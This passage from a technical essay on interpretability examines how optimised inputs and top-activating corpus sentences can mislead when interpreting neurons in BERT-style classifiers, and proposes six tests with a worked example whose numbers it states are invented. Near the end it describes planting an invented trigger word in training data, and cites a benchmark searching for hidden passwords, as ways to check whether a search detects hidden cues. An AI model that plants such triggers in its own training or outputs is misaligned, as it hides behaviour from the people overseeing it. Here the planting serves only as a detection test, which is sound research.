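They then tested 50 pairs of related things with four yes-or-no questions each, and could use 59% of the combinations of model and question. In about 21% of these, the blend's probability of "yes" or "no" was at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two words. This share ranged from 10% for Gemma 2 to 32% for Llama 3. A blend of two related words therefore usually behaves like something in between, but not reliably enough to skip testing the words.

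These results support searching over mixtures of words more than searching over free vectors. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of $c$, their midpoint has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each, which is 0.81 for $c = 0.3$. BERT's optimised vectors had an average cosine of 0.124 with their closest word, so they were much farther from the vocabulary than anything Marro and colleagues tested.

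Smooth behaviour between two words also doesn't make the nearest word a good description, as the soft prompts with irrelevant nearest words show.

### Real text can mislead too

If optimised inputs are this hard to interpret, corpus search looks like the safer reference. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that it can be just as misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a final-layer neuron most, reading the activation at the special token that starts every input. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three collections:

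| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | asking what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | events introduced by a date |
| Novels | a character taking out an object |

A researcher with only the first collection would have had good reason to think the neuron responded to song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

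They also showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions in the same layer, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but they were not evidence that the neuron was special. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of them. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the cluster depends on the collection.

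Annotators also introduce bias. One reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 38% of the random sets of sentences.

Some tendencies did hold in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each common token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs in one collection, but for fewer than one in ten million in all four if the collections were independent. So some neurons do track particular words across very different kinds of text, but the top ten sentences from one collection won't show which neurons these are.

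Optimised inputs have the advantage of not depending on a corpus in this way. But people still interpret the list of nearest words, and they can find a theme in it as easily as in ten sentences.

### Six tests for an interpretation

**Score the projected words.** Run the words that replaced the optimised vectors through the model and calculate how much of the activation they keep,

$$r = \frac{f(\text{words}) - f_0}{f(e^*) - f_0},$$

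where $e^*$ is the optimised input and $f_0$ is the average activation for random words. If $r$ is close to zero, the list describes the neighbourhood of a vector and not the unit, and there is no reason to interpret it. A small positive $r$ can still be informative if the words activate the unit far more than most of the vocabulary does. For longer inputs, remove each word in turn to find out which ones produce the activation.

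One test is to run each vocabulary word through the model alone and rank the results. If the projected words rank near the top, the two methods agree. If the top-ranked words have a different theme, the ranking is the better guide because it measures real inputs. Words that do well together but poorly alone suggest that the unit responds to a combination. The next step is then to keep the rest of the sentence fixed and try every word in one position at a time.

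Repeating the search from many starting points tests whether the result is stable. If the runs lead to the same words, it is stable, although it could still be an artefact. If they lead to different themes with similar activations, the unit may detect several things. If the activations differ a lot, the runs with lower activations probably got stuck in local maxima. If each run has probability $p$ of reaching a second theme, $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.2$, this is 11% with ten runs and about 1% with twenty.

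**Comparison with random directions and an untrained model.** One test is to run the same search on random directions in the neuron's layer, mix the resulting word lists with the real one, and ask people who don't know which is which to look for themes. If they find themes equally often, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did, a theme is no evidence that the neuron is special. The layer may still encode the theme, because a random direction in a trained network combines things the network has learned. The same search can be run on an untrained model for comparison. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in image networks often look interpretable, but less often than single neurons.

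Comparing the classifier with an untrained model tests whether training produced the theme. The untrained model should keep the same word embeddings and have random weights everywhere else. Cardoso and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks. They argue that optimised inputs avoid such spurious associations because these inputs cause the activation. But a person still has to work out what the words have in common, and can see a pattern in an untrained network's words too. A baseline without optimisation, which Yuan and colleagues' matching rates lacked, would also be worth adding.

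To test an interpretation, researchers can write down which new sentences should activate the unit and which should not before they measure any activations. The sentences should come from at least two kinds of text. If the prediction holds in only one kind, the interpretation applies only there. If the unit also responds to sentences outside the predicted group, the description is too narrow. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, one optimised image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. More varied optimised images pointed to fur texture instead, and the real photographs that activated the neuron included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

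Researchers can test the search by planting a cue. They add an invented word to a small share of the training texts, always with the same label, and train a small classifier on the full set. They confirm that adding the word to new texts changes the predicted label, then run the search on the class score. If the search finds the word, it can detect cues of that kind. If it misses the word even though the classifier clearly uses it, failing to find a cue elsewhere is no evidence that none exists.

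In the closest existing tests, Baeumel and colleagues recovered words from groups of neurons, and *ContextBench* searched for hidden passwords. Both tests used larger language models, so neither shows how well free vectors would do in a small classifier.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier for film reviews has a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and a researcher optimises a free vector to maximise the activation of one hidden neuron. The activation reaches 9.0, and the words nearest the vector are *flawless*, *superbly*, *dreadful*, *masterful* and *riveting*. The obvious interpretation is that the neuron detects praise and that *dreadful* appears because opposites often have similar embeddings.

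Run alone, the five words produce activations of 3.1, 2.9, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.4, an average of 2.74. Random words average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The share of the activation that the words keep is

$$r = \frac{2.74 - 0.2}{9.0 - 0.2} \approx 0.29.$$

This is a large loss, but the words still score about four standard deviations above the average word, so they are worth interpreting. *Dreadful* scores as highly as the words of praise, which means it isn't just an accident of the embeddings.

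The ranking of all 20,000 words confirms this. *Abysmal* comes first with a score of 3.6, and the top twenty contain eleven words of praise and nine of condemnation. The better interpretation is that the neuron detects strong opinions of either kind. Of twenty searches from different starting points, fourteen end near the original list, four end among strongly negative words with an activation of 8.7, and two get stuck at activations below 4.

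Raters who don't know the source of each list find a theme in 45 of 100 lists from random directions. Even if they always spotted a real theme, finding one would only about double the odds that it is real ($1/0.45 \approx 2.2$). The activations are better evidence, because the nearest words score four or more standard deviations above average for only 3 of the 100 random directions and for none of 100 neurons in untrained copies of the network.

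The researcher then predicts that strong opinions will push the neuron above 1.5 and that other sentences will not, and tests 100 new sentences of each type:

| Type of sentence | Film reviews above 1.5 | Restaurant reviews above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| strong praise | 84% | 79% |
| strong condemnation | 77% | 31% |
| mild opinion | 12% | 15% |
| no opinion | 4% | 6% |

The prediction fails for negative restaurant reviews, where people write *filthy* and *inedible* instead of *abysmal*. In a further test on film reviews, replacing *superbly* with *competently* lowers the average activation from 2.8 to 0.9, but putting *not* before *superbly* lowers it only to 2.6.

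Finally, the researcher trains ten copies of the classifier with a planted word and ten with a planted two-word phrase, and checks that each copy uses its planted word or phrase. The search on the class score puts the planted word among the five nearest words in eight of ten copies, but recovers the planted phrase in only one of ten. So the lack of phrases in the neuron's results is not evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to phrases.

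The neuron responds to strong praise in both kinds of review and to strong condemnation in the vocabulary of film reviews, and it largely ignores a preceding *not*. It is therefore not a praise detector, and the classifier can't determine from its activation alone whether a film review is positive. The optimised vector pointed towards the right words, but the researcher needed the ranking of single words to correct the interpretation and the new sentences to find its limits. The researcher can't explain the 71% of the activation that disappeared with the projection, and has no grounds for attributing it to any feature of language.
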